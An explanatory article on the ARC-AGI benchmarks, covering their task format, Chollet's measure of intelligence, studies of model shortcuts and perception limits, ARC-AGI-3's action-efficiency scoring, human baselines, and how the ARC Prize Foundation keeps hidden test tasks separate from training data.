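# ARC-AGI: what it measures, and how its separation of training and test tasks differs from evolutionary search at inference

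## What an ARC-AGI task is and how it is answered

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the series and runs competitions on it. In the first two versions, a solver gets a few worked examples that follow one unstated rule, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. In the third, the solver gets no examples and must learn an unexplained game by playing it. Every puzzle has its own rule, because Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

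ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a puzzle, or "task," small enough to solve in one's head. Each grid has two rows and two columns, with a slash separating the top row from the bottom. The numbers stand for colors, and 0 is the background.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
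| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

From pair 1 alone, the rule could be to fill the grid with the color in the top-left cell or with the one color that isn't background. Both rules turn the first input into four 1s. Pair 2 rules out the top-left rule, because its top-left cell holds a 0 but its output is all 4s. Pairs 2 and 3 both fit the other rule, though pair 3 adds little because its 6 is in the same cell as the 4 in pair 2. The one non-background color in the test input is 8, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8.

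### The format

Real tasks look like this one but are bigger. A grid can be from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which the task files store as the integers 0 to 9 and people see as colors. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the median grid of the original collection as 9 cells high and 10 wide. A task usually has three demonstration pairs and one test input. In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), 68% of the tasks tested on human volunteers had one test input and 29% had two.

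The solver sees the input and output of every demonstration pair, but only the input of the test pair. It must build the whole output grid, including choosing its height and width, because a rule can crop or enlarge the input. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository that holds the tasks, the solver gets two attempts per test input, and every cell must match the hidden output. A task with several test inputs counts as solved only when all of them are right. People and machines get the same number of attempts. Chollet originally allowed three, to account for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in entering the answer.

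Because an answer must match exactly, a random guess is very unlikely to be correct. There are 10,000 ways to fill the 2 by 2 answer above, and 10 to the power of 100 ways to fill a 10 by 10 grid. A solver that finds the rule but gets one cell wrong on both attempts scores zero, the same as a solver that never finds the rule. Some teams track the share of correct cells while they develop a system, but it doesn't count toward the score.

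### Core knowledge

To guess an unstated rule, a solver needs some sense of which rules are plausible. For ARC-AGI, that sense comes from "core knowledge," a small set of concepts that children pick up very early, typically before the age of four according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Chollet listed these concepts in 2019 so that nobody would have to guess what the test assumed.

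Much of this prior knowledge concerns objects. Cells that touch or share a color belong to one object, an object still exists when noise or another object covers part of it, and objects can affect one another by contact. In one of Chollet's tasks, a red shape slides toward a blue one until they touch, and in another, a diagonal line grows until it rebounds from a red obstacle. Knowledge of numbers includes counting, comparing, sorting, and adding or subtracting quantities up to about ten. Basic geometry covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and inside versus outside. Chollet also listed goal-directedness, which means seeing an input and an output as the start and end of a deliberate process, but he thought a solver might manage without it.

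The tasks use no language, historical facts or pictures of real-world things. This is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair, because if a task needs only what a small child knows, someone who has read more has no advantage on it. The list limits only what a task may require, though, so a solver may use much more knowledge than that. A large language model has been trained on much of the internet, and possibly on many puzzles of this kind.

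### Three versions

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has 800 public tasks and fewer hidden ones. Many require a single transformation, such as "objects fall down." People need about 30 seconds for an average task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), while AI systems made slow progress until late 2024. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* credits OpenAI's o3-preview, an experimental reasoning model, with the first effective solution in December 2024.

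ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. One reason for the new version was that brute-force search could solve many of the old tasks. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries to the first public competition, held in 2020, had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by searching through combinations of simple grid operations. The designers therefore removed the tasks that this kind of search had solved and wrote new ones that combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the colored objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a symbol in the grid determines how the rule applies.

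The designers also tested the candidate tasks on 407 people and kept a task for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it. This rule is the basis for the frequent statement that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't mean that any one person can. Across the whole study, including tasks the designers later dropped, 62% of attempts at a test input succeeded. It is unclear how long people take, because the 2025 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes per task and the foundation's 2026 paper gives about 5 minutes.

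ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, drops the example pairs. Each task is a small turn-based game, which the designers call an environment, on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In its prompt, the ARC Prize Foundation tells language models that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to send a move. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

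Unlike a solver of the older tasks, which is given its evidence, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to gather evidence by taking actions in the game. Each action counts against the player, because the score depends on how many it takes compared with people. Thinking does not count as an action. A language model also needs software called a harness, which supplies the game's frames along with any memory and tools, and passes the model's moves back to the game.

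By November 2026 the best models had nearly or fully saturated all three versions, according to the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC-AGI-3 result used a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes.

### Training data, test data and overfitting

The value of such scores depends on a precaution used throughout machine learning, which is to test a program on examples it was not trained on. Suppose a developer trains a program on ten thousand labeled photographs of cats and dogs, then tests it on the same photographs. A perfect score could mean that the program has learned what cats and dogs look like, or only that it has stored ten thousand answers. To find out which, the developer holds some photographs back, trains the program on the rest, and counts only its score on the ones held back.

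A program has overfitted when it does well on the cases used to build it but badly on new ones, because it has learned particulars of its training examples instead of the general pattern. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that this often surprises developers, who see good results until they release the program. A held-out test can also miss overfitting if the test data closely resemble the training data or if information about the test leaks into training.

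ARC-AGI separates training from test both between tasks and within each grid task. Developers may train on the public tasks, but the tasks that count toward official scores are supposed to be new to the system and its developers. Each grid task's file labels the demonstration pairs "train" and the remaining pair "test," as if the task were a small machine-learning problem with three training examples.

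Overfitting can happen at that tiny scale too, as the 2 by 2 task shows. The rule "fill the grid with the color found in the left column" gets all three demonstration pairs right, because the 1, the 4 and the 6 all happen to be on the left. In the test input the 8 is on the right, so the left column contains only background and the rule wrongly produces a blank grid. Most people would never think of this rule, because mentioning the column is a needless complication. Whenever people solve one of these puzzles, they rely on a preference for simpler rules, usually without noticing. A computer program that searches for any rule consistent with the examples has no such preference unless someone builds it in or the program learns it.

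### Adapting during the test

A conventional neural network learns during training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights then stay fixed at inference, when people use the trained model on new inputs. This works well for recognizing cats in photographs, because the next cat will look much like the previous ones. It is poorly suited to ARC-AGI, where the rule of a test task appears for the first time in the test itself. A system that only retrieves what it has stored can succeed only if it has already stored something close to that rule.

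Test-time adaptation is any change a system makes to itself, its notes or its candidate solutions after it has seen a test task. Chollet and colleagues describe two routes. A system can search for a solution, for instance by writing out long chains of reasoning or by generating small programs and checking them against the demonstration pairs. It can also continue training during the test by adjusting its weights on the task's few examples. They report that every top team in the 2024 competition used some form of adaptation.

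A system can also learn by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 games by trying short batches of moves, each meant to test a hypothesis about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which it can still read when the earlier part of the game no longer fits in the model's context window. The agent's weights are not trained on the test games, but its behavior changes over the course of a game because it can read its own files.

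The rules allow all of this. The demonstration pairs include their answers so that the solver can learn from them, and a person who studies three examples until they see the pattern is adapting too. On a grid task, only the correct test output is hidden. A system may write a thousand candidate programs, run each one on the demonstration inputs, and look at what each would do to the test input. If the left-column rule produces a blank grid when the three demonstrations are solidly colored, the system might well treat that as evidence against the rule. But it has to choose its two answers without knowing whether either is right.

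## What the benchmark is designed to measure

Chollet designed ARC-AGI because most AI benchmarks measure skill at a task, and developers can increase that skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program can therefore become excellent at one game and remain useless at everything else. Its score on that game reflects how much data and work its developers put in, and is poor evidence of how well it would learn a different game.

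He proposed measuring the learning instead. On his definition, the intelligence of a system is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks," taking into account what the system knew at the start, what it experienced while learning, and how far it had to generalize. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
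|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill that counts as success on a task |
| ω | A weight for the task, so that ω × θ is the value of succeeding at it |
| C | A curriculum: one possible sequence of examples and feedback that gets the system to θ |
| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum (Σ adds up the results over all of them) |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: how much of the solution the training examples leave open |
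| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system contains before it starts learning |
| E | Experience: how much relevant information, new to the system, it receives while learning |

GD, P and E are all fractions of the same quantity, the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch, but only 400 bits if the programmer can reuse parts of the untrained system. The system then already held 60% of the solution, so P is 0.6. Generalization difficulty (GD) depends on how much the shortest program that does best on the training examples helps in writing the shortest program that succeeds on the test. GD is 0 if the first program also succeeds on the test, and approaches 1 if it is almost no help. GD is close to 0 for the 2 by 2 puzzle, because the simplest rule that fits its three demonstration pairs is also the right one.

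Two imaginary solvers both solve the same task and so get the same score. One learns from the demonstration pairs alone, while the other has also practiced on thousands of puzzles with related rules. For both solvers, ω × θ is 1, P is 0.2, GD is 0.5, and there is a single curriculum with probability 1. E is 0.2 for the unpracticed solver and 0.6 for the practiced one, so the results are 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The practiced solver rates half as intelligent for the same achievement. In reality, its practice would probably lower GD too, because the test puzzle now resembles something in its training. With GD at 0.1, its result drops to 0.125, a tenth of the other solver's. Counting the practice as priors instead of experience would leave the sum P + E the same.

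Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task and nobody knows how much of an ARC solution a large language model already contains. Chollet acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify generalization difficulty. The benchmark is instead designed to hold the terms of the formula roughly constant. Its tasks require only core knowledge, which limits the priors a solver needs. Three demonstration pairs supply very little experience, and a new rule for every task should keep generalization difficulty high. The score counts successes, and how well it serves as a proxy for I depends on whether those controls hold for the system being tested.

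### Tasks that are new to the developers

Holding back some of the photographs, as in the cat-and-dog example, shows whether a program can handle pictures it hasn't seen. Chollet calls this ability system-centric generalization. He thinks it is too weak a test of intelligence, because the developer may have seen what the program hasn't. For example, a developer could study a hundred ARC tasks and write a routine for each. The program could then solve those tasks without any training, even though each was new to it, because the developer had already learned how to solve them.

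Chollet wants to test developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, so the tasks used for official scoring stay private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives a similar reason for limiting the knowledge that tasks require. If a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge."

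How new a task has to be is less clear. In the first two versions, developers know the format and have hundreds of public examples, so only the rules of the hidden tasks can be new to them. The foundation is stricter with ARC-AGI-3, whose official leaderboard is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* compares such a model to a person who walks into the testing center with no prior knowledge of the test. This standard is hard to enforce because companies know about the benchmark and train on much of the internet, and the foundation promises only to discount the effects of direct targeting "to the extent possible."

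### From a score to fluid intelligence

ARC Prize wants to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason, solve novel problems and adapt. It contrasts this with crystallized intelligence, which relies on accumulated knowledge and skills. The argument from a high score to fluid intelligence goes roughly like this:

1. The system solved tasks whose rules were new to it and to its developers.
2. The tasks require only core knowledge, so stored knowledge didn't produce the answers.
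3. A correct grid means that the system worked out the rule.
4. It worked out the rule efficiently, without trying an enormous number of possibilities.
5. An ability that works on new grid puzzles also works on new problems of other kinds.

Keeping the tasks private supports the claim that they are new, though an unpublished task can still closely resemble published ones. The claim about stored knowledge is weaker, because the core-knowledge list restricts only the tasks, and a solver can still use knowledge outside it.

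Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran a simple check on this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Language models usually receive ARC grids as digits that stand for arbitrary colors. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its accuracy fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other.

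They attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks in the usual format. This was a preliminary test of one model, and a language model may find rows of punctuation harder to read than rows of digits for reasons unrelated to ARC. Still, a person who had grasped the rules wouldn't care which symbols stood for which colors. But the model kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success.

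### Right answers and intended rules

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues have focused on whether a solver that produces a correct grid has also found the correct rule. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argued that ARC doesn't systematically test whether a solver understands a concept. A system might solve one puzzle about objects inside a frame and fail the next. They therefore wrote easier puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different," with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 test cases. Someone who understands a concept should be able to handle all its variations. In 2023, people handled these variations far better than AI programs did.

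The scores were very different two years later, when Beger and colleagues gave the 480 cases to three reasoning models and asked each for a grid and a statement of the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right from text, compared with 73% for people, who had worked from images. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the demonstrations in some other way, and those that were wrong.

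In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encodes their color, and removed the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations, but it treats color codes as quantities, and it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 found the values that occurred least often and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct.

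The results below are for models that could also run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids from text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When people produced a correct grid, the rule they gave was unintended or wrong only about 7% of the time. That figure may be too low, since about 19% of their correct grids came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. A model may also not have used the rule it stated, though its grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from tables of digits. Beger and colleagues concede this, but argue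 that a high score still isn't enough to infer humanlike abstraction. For these models, the score overstated how often they had found the idea the puzzle was about.

A rule may generalize even if it isn't the one the designers had in mind, but with one test input it's hard to tell whether it does or just happened to work on that grid. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a generator that represents each puzzle as a program and can produce any number of examples of it. The paper's 1,600 new tasks each have three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the tasks.

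If a model either had the rule for a task and always applied it correctly, or didn't have the rule at all, those two figures would be about the same. If each test input had an independent 63% chance of success, a model would get all ten right on only about 1% of tasks. The actual result is in between, which suggests that models often have a method that works on some inputs and fails on others. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying a correct rule. The study also covers only open-weight models and small models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure the best systems.

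Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of tasks. These clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recoloring, removal or movement, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. They clustered less by concepts like "inside and outside." So the models seem to form abstractions that carry over from one task to another, but not always the ones the designers built the tasks around.

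### Seeing the grid

Shortcuts make a high score less convincing as evidence of reasoning. A model may also fail because it can't make out the grid, in which case its low score is not evidence of weak reasoning.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this by splitting the task into two steps. Normally, a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, sees all of a puzzle's images at once and answers. In the split version, the model first describes each image without seeing the others, so the descriptions can't compare input with output. It then solves the puzzle with the descriptions added. The split version did significantly better. A weaker model reasoning with a strong model's descriptions also came close to the strong model working alone. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers attributed about 80% of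 failures to errors in perception.

That 80% depends partly on how they counted. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and the first step is seeing the demonstrations. If a model misread a grid, they counted a perception failure even if the model would have reasoned badly anyway. They also took their puzzles from three similar collections, Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO, rather than from ARC-AGI itself.

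Official ARC-AGI-1 and 2 evaluations normally give language models text, so difficulty with images affects those scores only indirectly, but it matters much more when models are tested on images. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, did worse than GPT-4 did with text alone. When Beger and colleagues switched o3 from text to images without letting it run code, its accuracy fell from 77% to 6%. As the table shows, models working from images stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid.

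The foundation made the ARC-AGI-3 games turn-based so that they would test reasoning and not perception, but whether they do is still disputed. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can read the frames well enough, because some of them solved games through the same interface once they had a suitable harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With the board as a 64 by 64 table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image, 12 with an image and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write search code, compared with about 10 for people.

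This was a single trial on an easy level. On a harder level, the model succeeded after a briefing about what each object was and how the game worked, which gave away much of what a player has to discover. Another of Banwait's results suggests that a player who sees the board clearly still has to experiment. On 23 other games, Banwait's software reconstructed the layout perfectly, but its guesses about what the objects did were right only 6% to 50% of the time. The foundation's evidence isn't decisive either, because at least one of the harnesses let the model process frames with its own Python code, which may have helped it to see as well as to plan.

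Either way, the objection applies to failures, because a model that solves nearly every task must have perceived the grids well enough, with or without help.

### Beyond colored grids

A solver that finds every intended rule has shown only that it can do so on grids. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC tests perceptual analogy, or reasoning about visible patterns, while serious inductive reasoning, as in science, almost always involves stating hypotheses and evidence in language. It also suggests that leaving out language to be fair to people might make the test unfair to language models. ARC Prize defends leaving out language by arguing that any language is a cultural artifact, so using one would disadvantage whoever hadn't learned it. That seems right for comparing people with machines, but it doesn't answer the objection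 that the tasks cover only part of reasoning.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. But it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, and ARC-AGI probably doesn't depend on a stronger claim.

ARC does need evidence that its scores predict something outside the benchmark. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody had established this kind of validity. The foundation now cites timing as evidence. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while companies were making language models bigger, then rose with the first reasoning models in late 2024, signaling the arrival of the systems behind today's coding agents. This is suggestive, but it is only one episode. *ARC-AGI-3* also weakens the broader inference. It describes those reasoning models as reliable only in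 fields where they have enough knowledge and can check their answers exactly, and argues that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in that way. If that description is right, the ability that solved the grid puzzles didn't carry over to every kind of new problem.

### Cost per task and action efficiency

Efficiency is central to the definition, but a percentage score doesn't measure it. ARC Prize's leaderboards partly account for it by plotting each score against the cost of the run. The cost per task helps distinguish a system that finds a rule with little computation from one that generates thousands of candidates. More computation can raise a score considerably. Beger and colleagues recount that the experimental o3 model scored 76% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting.

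Cost is a rough measure of learning efficiency, though. It depends on what companies charge, and it falls when chips get cheaper even if the system learns no better. It also leaves out training, where a large model gets most of its experience. Two systems with the same cost per task could have very different values of P and E in the formula.

ARC-AGI-3 adds a second measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, the scorer divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the agent took, then squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Squaring lowers the score of an agent that takes twice as many actions as people from 50%, which the designers considered too generous, to 25%.

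In official runs, the foundation limits costs by stopping an agent once it has used five times the median number of actions humans used on a level. An unfinished level scores zero, so the agent in the 100-action example would score zero instead of 1%.

Playing better than people earns a small bonus, with a cap of 115% per level. The cap keeps a lucky exploit, say 2 actions on a level that takes people 20, from dominating the score for the game. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%, and Banwait also applies the limit after squaring.)

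Later levels count more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. A level's weight is its number, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. An agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or about 67%, however fast it was. The overall result is the average across games.

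Under these scoring choices, an agent that finishes a game can score lower than one that gets stuck. An agent that plays the first three of five levels exactly at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. Another agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each scores 25%. A low RHAE therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can't win.

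RHAE does not count computation between actions. An agent can reason for an hour, write code, or simulate dozens of plans before pressing a key, and RHAE counts one action. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much evidence a player needs, because players get evidence by acting. But *ARC-AGI-3* also presents the action count as a proxy for time and computation, which doesn't work for an agent that uses more computation to take fewer actions. That extra computation shows up only on the cost axis.

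Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that reporting computation doesn't show whether the extra work produced better hypotheses or just more guesses, and that human-like action counts don't show what the agent learned. They suggest deliberately changing a task and observing how the solver responds. Its behavior should stay essentially the same when the colors and positions change but the rule doesn't, and should change to match when the rule changes but everything else looks similar. In a game, the experimenter could introduce evidence against the agent's current hypothesis and see whether the agent revises the relevant part or just tries again. ARC-AGI scores include no such test.

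### The human baselines

A comparison with people also depends on which people are included. For ARC-AGI-1, Beger and colleagues cite a study by LeGris and colleagues in which people averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers required only that at least two people had solved each task.

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline came from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had no instructions and one attempt per game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a limit of 30. They could restart a level at any time, and some who had found a solution restarted to improve their efficiency, though this usually took them longer overall. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games, apparently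 because they had misunderstood the bonus. Ten people tried each game, and it remained a candidate only if at least two of them finished every level.

To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and takes the "upper-median" player, for instance third place out of four or five. On the last level of a hard game, there may be as few as two people to rank. Because the baseline excludes people who didn't finish the level, an average participant, who fails some games outright, would score below 100%. Each level has its own ranking, so the baseline for a whole game can combine the play of several people.

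### The residual gap

The foundation now claims less about what a high score shows. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, defined as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The gap changes as AI improves, so the foundation moves on to another version when systems solve the current one.

On this reading, a low score is more informative than a high one, because it shows something that people can do and AI can't. A high score means that this gap has closed. This reading doesn't depend on the weakest step in the argument from scores to fluid intelligence, which is the claim that success on grids carries over to every other kind of problem.

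ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI," so AI scores on a new version will start low almost by design. Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, and by November the best had nearly saturated it. The launch scores showed that the designers had found games that people could learn and the models available then could not, but they didn't show how large the remaining gap was overall or how long it would last.

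## How training tasks and test tasks are kept apart

The argument that a high score shows fluid intelligence assumes that the tasks were new to the system and its developers. ARC Prize relies on two separations. Between-task separation means that neither the system nor its developers had access to the scored tasks beforehand. Within-task separation means that while working on a task, the system receives the demonstration pairs and the test input, but never the hidden output.

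Keeping test tasks out of the training data and hiding their outputs during the test are separate safeguards, and either can fail without the other. If a hidden task leaks into a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer even if the output is hidden during the test. And if a program could check whether each guess was right, it could keep guessing until it found the correct grid, even on a task that was never in its training data.

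For a grid task from one of the hidden sets, the arrangement looks like this:

| | Before the test | While the system works on the task | After it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's developers | The format, and public tasks with their answers | Nothing | A score for the whole set |
| The model | Its training data, which may include public tasks | Demonstration pairs and test input | Nothing |
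| The search loop, if there is one | Nothing from this task | The same, plus what each candidate program produces from every input | Nothing |
| The scorer | The hidden output | Nothing from the solver | Up to two answers, which it compares with the hidden output |

A search loop is software that generates candidate solutions and checks them against the demonstration pairs.

ARC-AGI-3 has no hidden output grid. Players see the result of every move and find out when they finish a level, so feedback that would invalidate a grid task is normal in a game. Keeping test games separate from training games matters even more here, because an agent that already knew a game could skip the exploration and easily finish in fewer actions than humans.

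### The sets and their sizes

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training tasks, 400 evaluation tasks | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 demonstration games | 55 | 55 |

The training tasks in ARC-AGI-2 range from very easy to very difficult, and Chollet and colleagues invite developers to train systems on them. Developers can test their systems on the public evaluation tasks, but ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden tasks.

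The foundation added the first semi-private set in 2024, when it opened a leaderboard for systems that need internet access, including commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the set's 100 tasks as "used to assess overfitting." The private tasks decide the final ranking in the foundation's competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Despite its name, the live "public leaderboard" that Kaggle shows during the ARC-AGI-2 contest uses scores from the semi-private tasks. Frieder's best public-leaderboard score of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 was therefore on unpublished tasks.

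Chollet and colleagues used results from human testing to make the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets equally difficult. They expect the scores of a system that hasn't overfitted to differ by less than one percentage point across the sets.

By contrast, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 kept most of the games hidden and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, with little overlap in how they work. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that if hidden tasks closely resemble public ones, a company can train a model on so many similar tasks that it hardly needs to adapt during the test. But making the hidden games different also makes a difference between public and hidden scores harder to interpret.

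### How ARC Prize enforces the separation

In the Kaggle competitions, entrants upload everything their system needs, and it runs on the tasks there without internet access, so it can't send the tasks anywhere or use a larger model hosted elsewhere. It also has to run on the hardware provided. Frieder's 2026 system had four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3, which meant heavily compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters.

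The limits on computation are also meant to prevent brute-force search. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out that someone with a data center could have solved the original tasks this way at modest cost.

The private sets used in these competitions are the best protected against leaks, but high scores are possible there too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

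Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't hand over their best models, so the foundation has to send them the tasks. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires a zero-data-retention agreement with every provider, under which the provider keeps none of the tasks it receives.

The foundation has gone without results to keep this rule. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on the condition that it could retain users' data. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model rather than expose its hidden tasks. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic began to back away from the requirement in September, after businesses also objected. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which Faisal reports as the highest score in the simpler of the foundation's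 two official harnesses.

On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a commercial model receives a task and returns a grid. By default, it does this without running code or using other tools. The foundation turns web search off because a search could leak hidden tasks to the web. If it allows a tool, it says so in the model's published configuration file.

Outside developers can also ask the foundation to verify an open-source system, though it accepts few of these requests. Staff audit the code to check that it doesn't log the tasks or contact unknown services. They then swap in the semi-private tasks and run the system themselves, for up to 12 hours. These runs are less secure than those in the competition, because a system may use rented outside computers and call commercial models. The foundation rarely accepts systems that send data to services it doesn't trust.

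The policy requires commercial services to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the assumption that a company with many customers is under pressure to build models that work on more than a benchmark. This assumption is somewhat optimistic, since large companies also advertise their benchmark scores.

Each reported score comes from a single run, not an average, and the policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000. In principle, these rules limit both the computation behind a score and the number of times ARC Prize sends the tasks outside the organization, but neither limit is very tight for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and all twelve runs exceeded the cap, costing from $17,332 to $49,791. The policy refers readers to these results without mentioning an exception.

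The last defense is to replace the tasks. ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year, so that attention moves to new tasks as the old ones become more exposed. This schedule is recent. The second version came more than five years after the first, and the third came only a year later. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

### The gap between public and semi-private scores

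The foundation also looks for signs of overfitting in the scores. Anyone can access the public tasks, so overfitting should raise a system's public score more than its semi-private score. A test the foundation ran on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 shows that the gap between the two scores can be both informative and ambiguous.

| System | Public evaluation tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% |
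| icecuber | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The program icecuber won the 2020 competition by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine several Python programs for a task and submitted the most promising ones. The two systems scored almost the same on public tasks, but Greenblatt's scored two and a half times as high on semi-private tasks.

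ARC Prize didn't know why most scores fell and offered four possible reasons: the sets were small, models had trained on the public tasks, developers had overfitted their solutions to those tasks, or the public tasks were easier.

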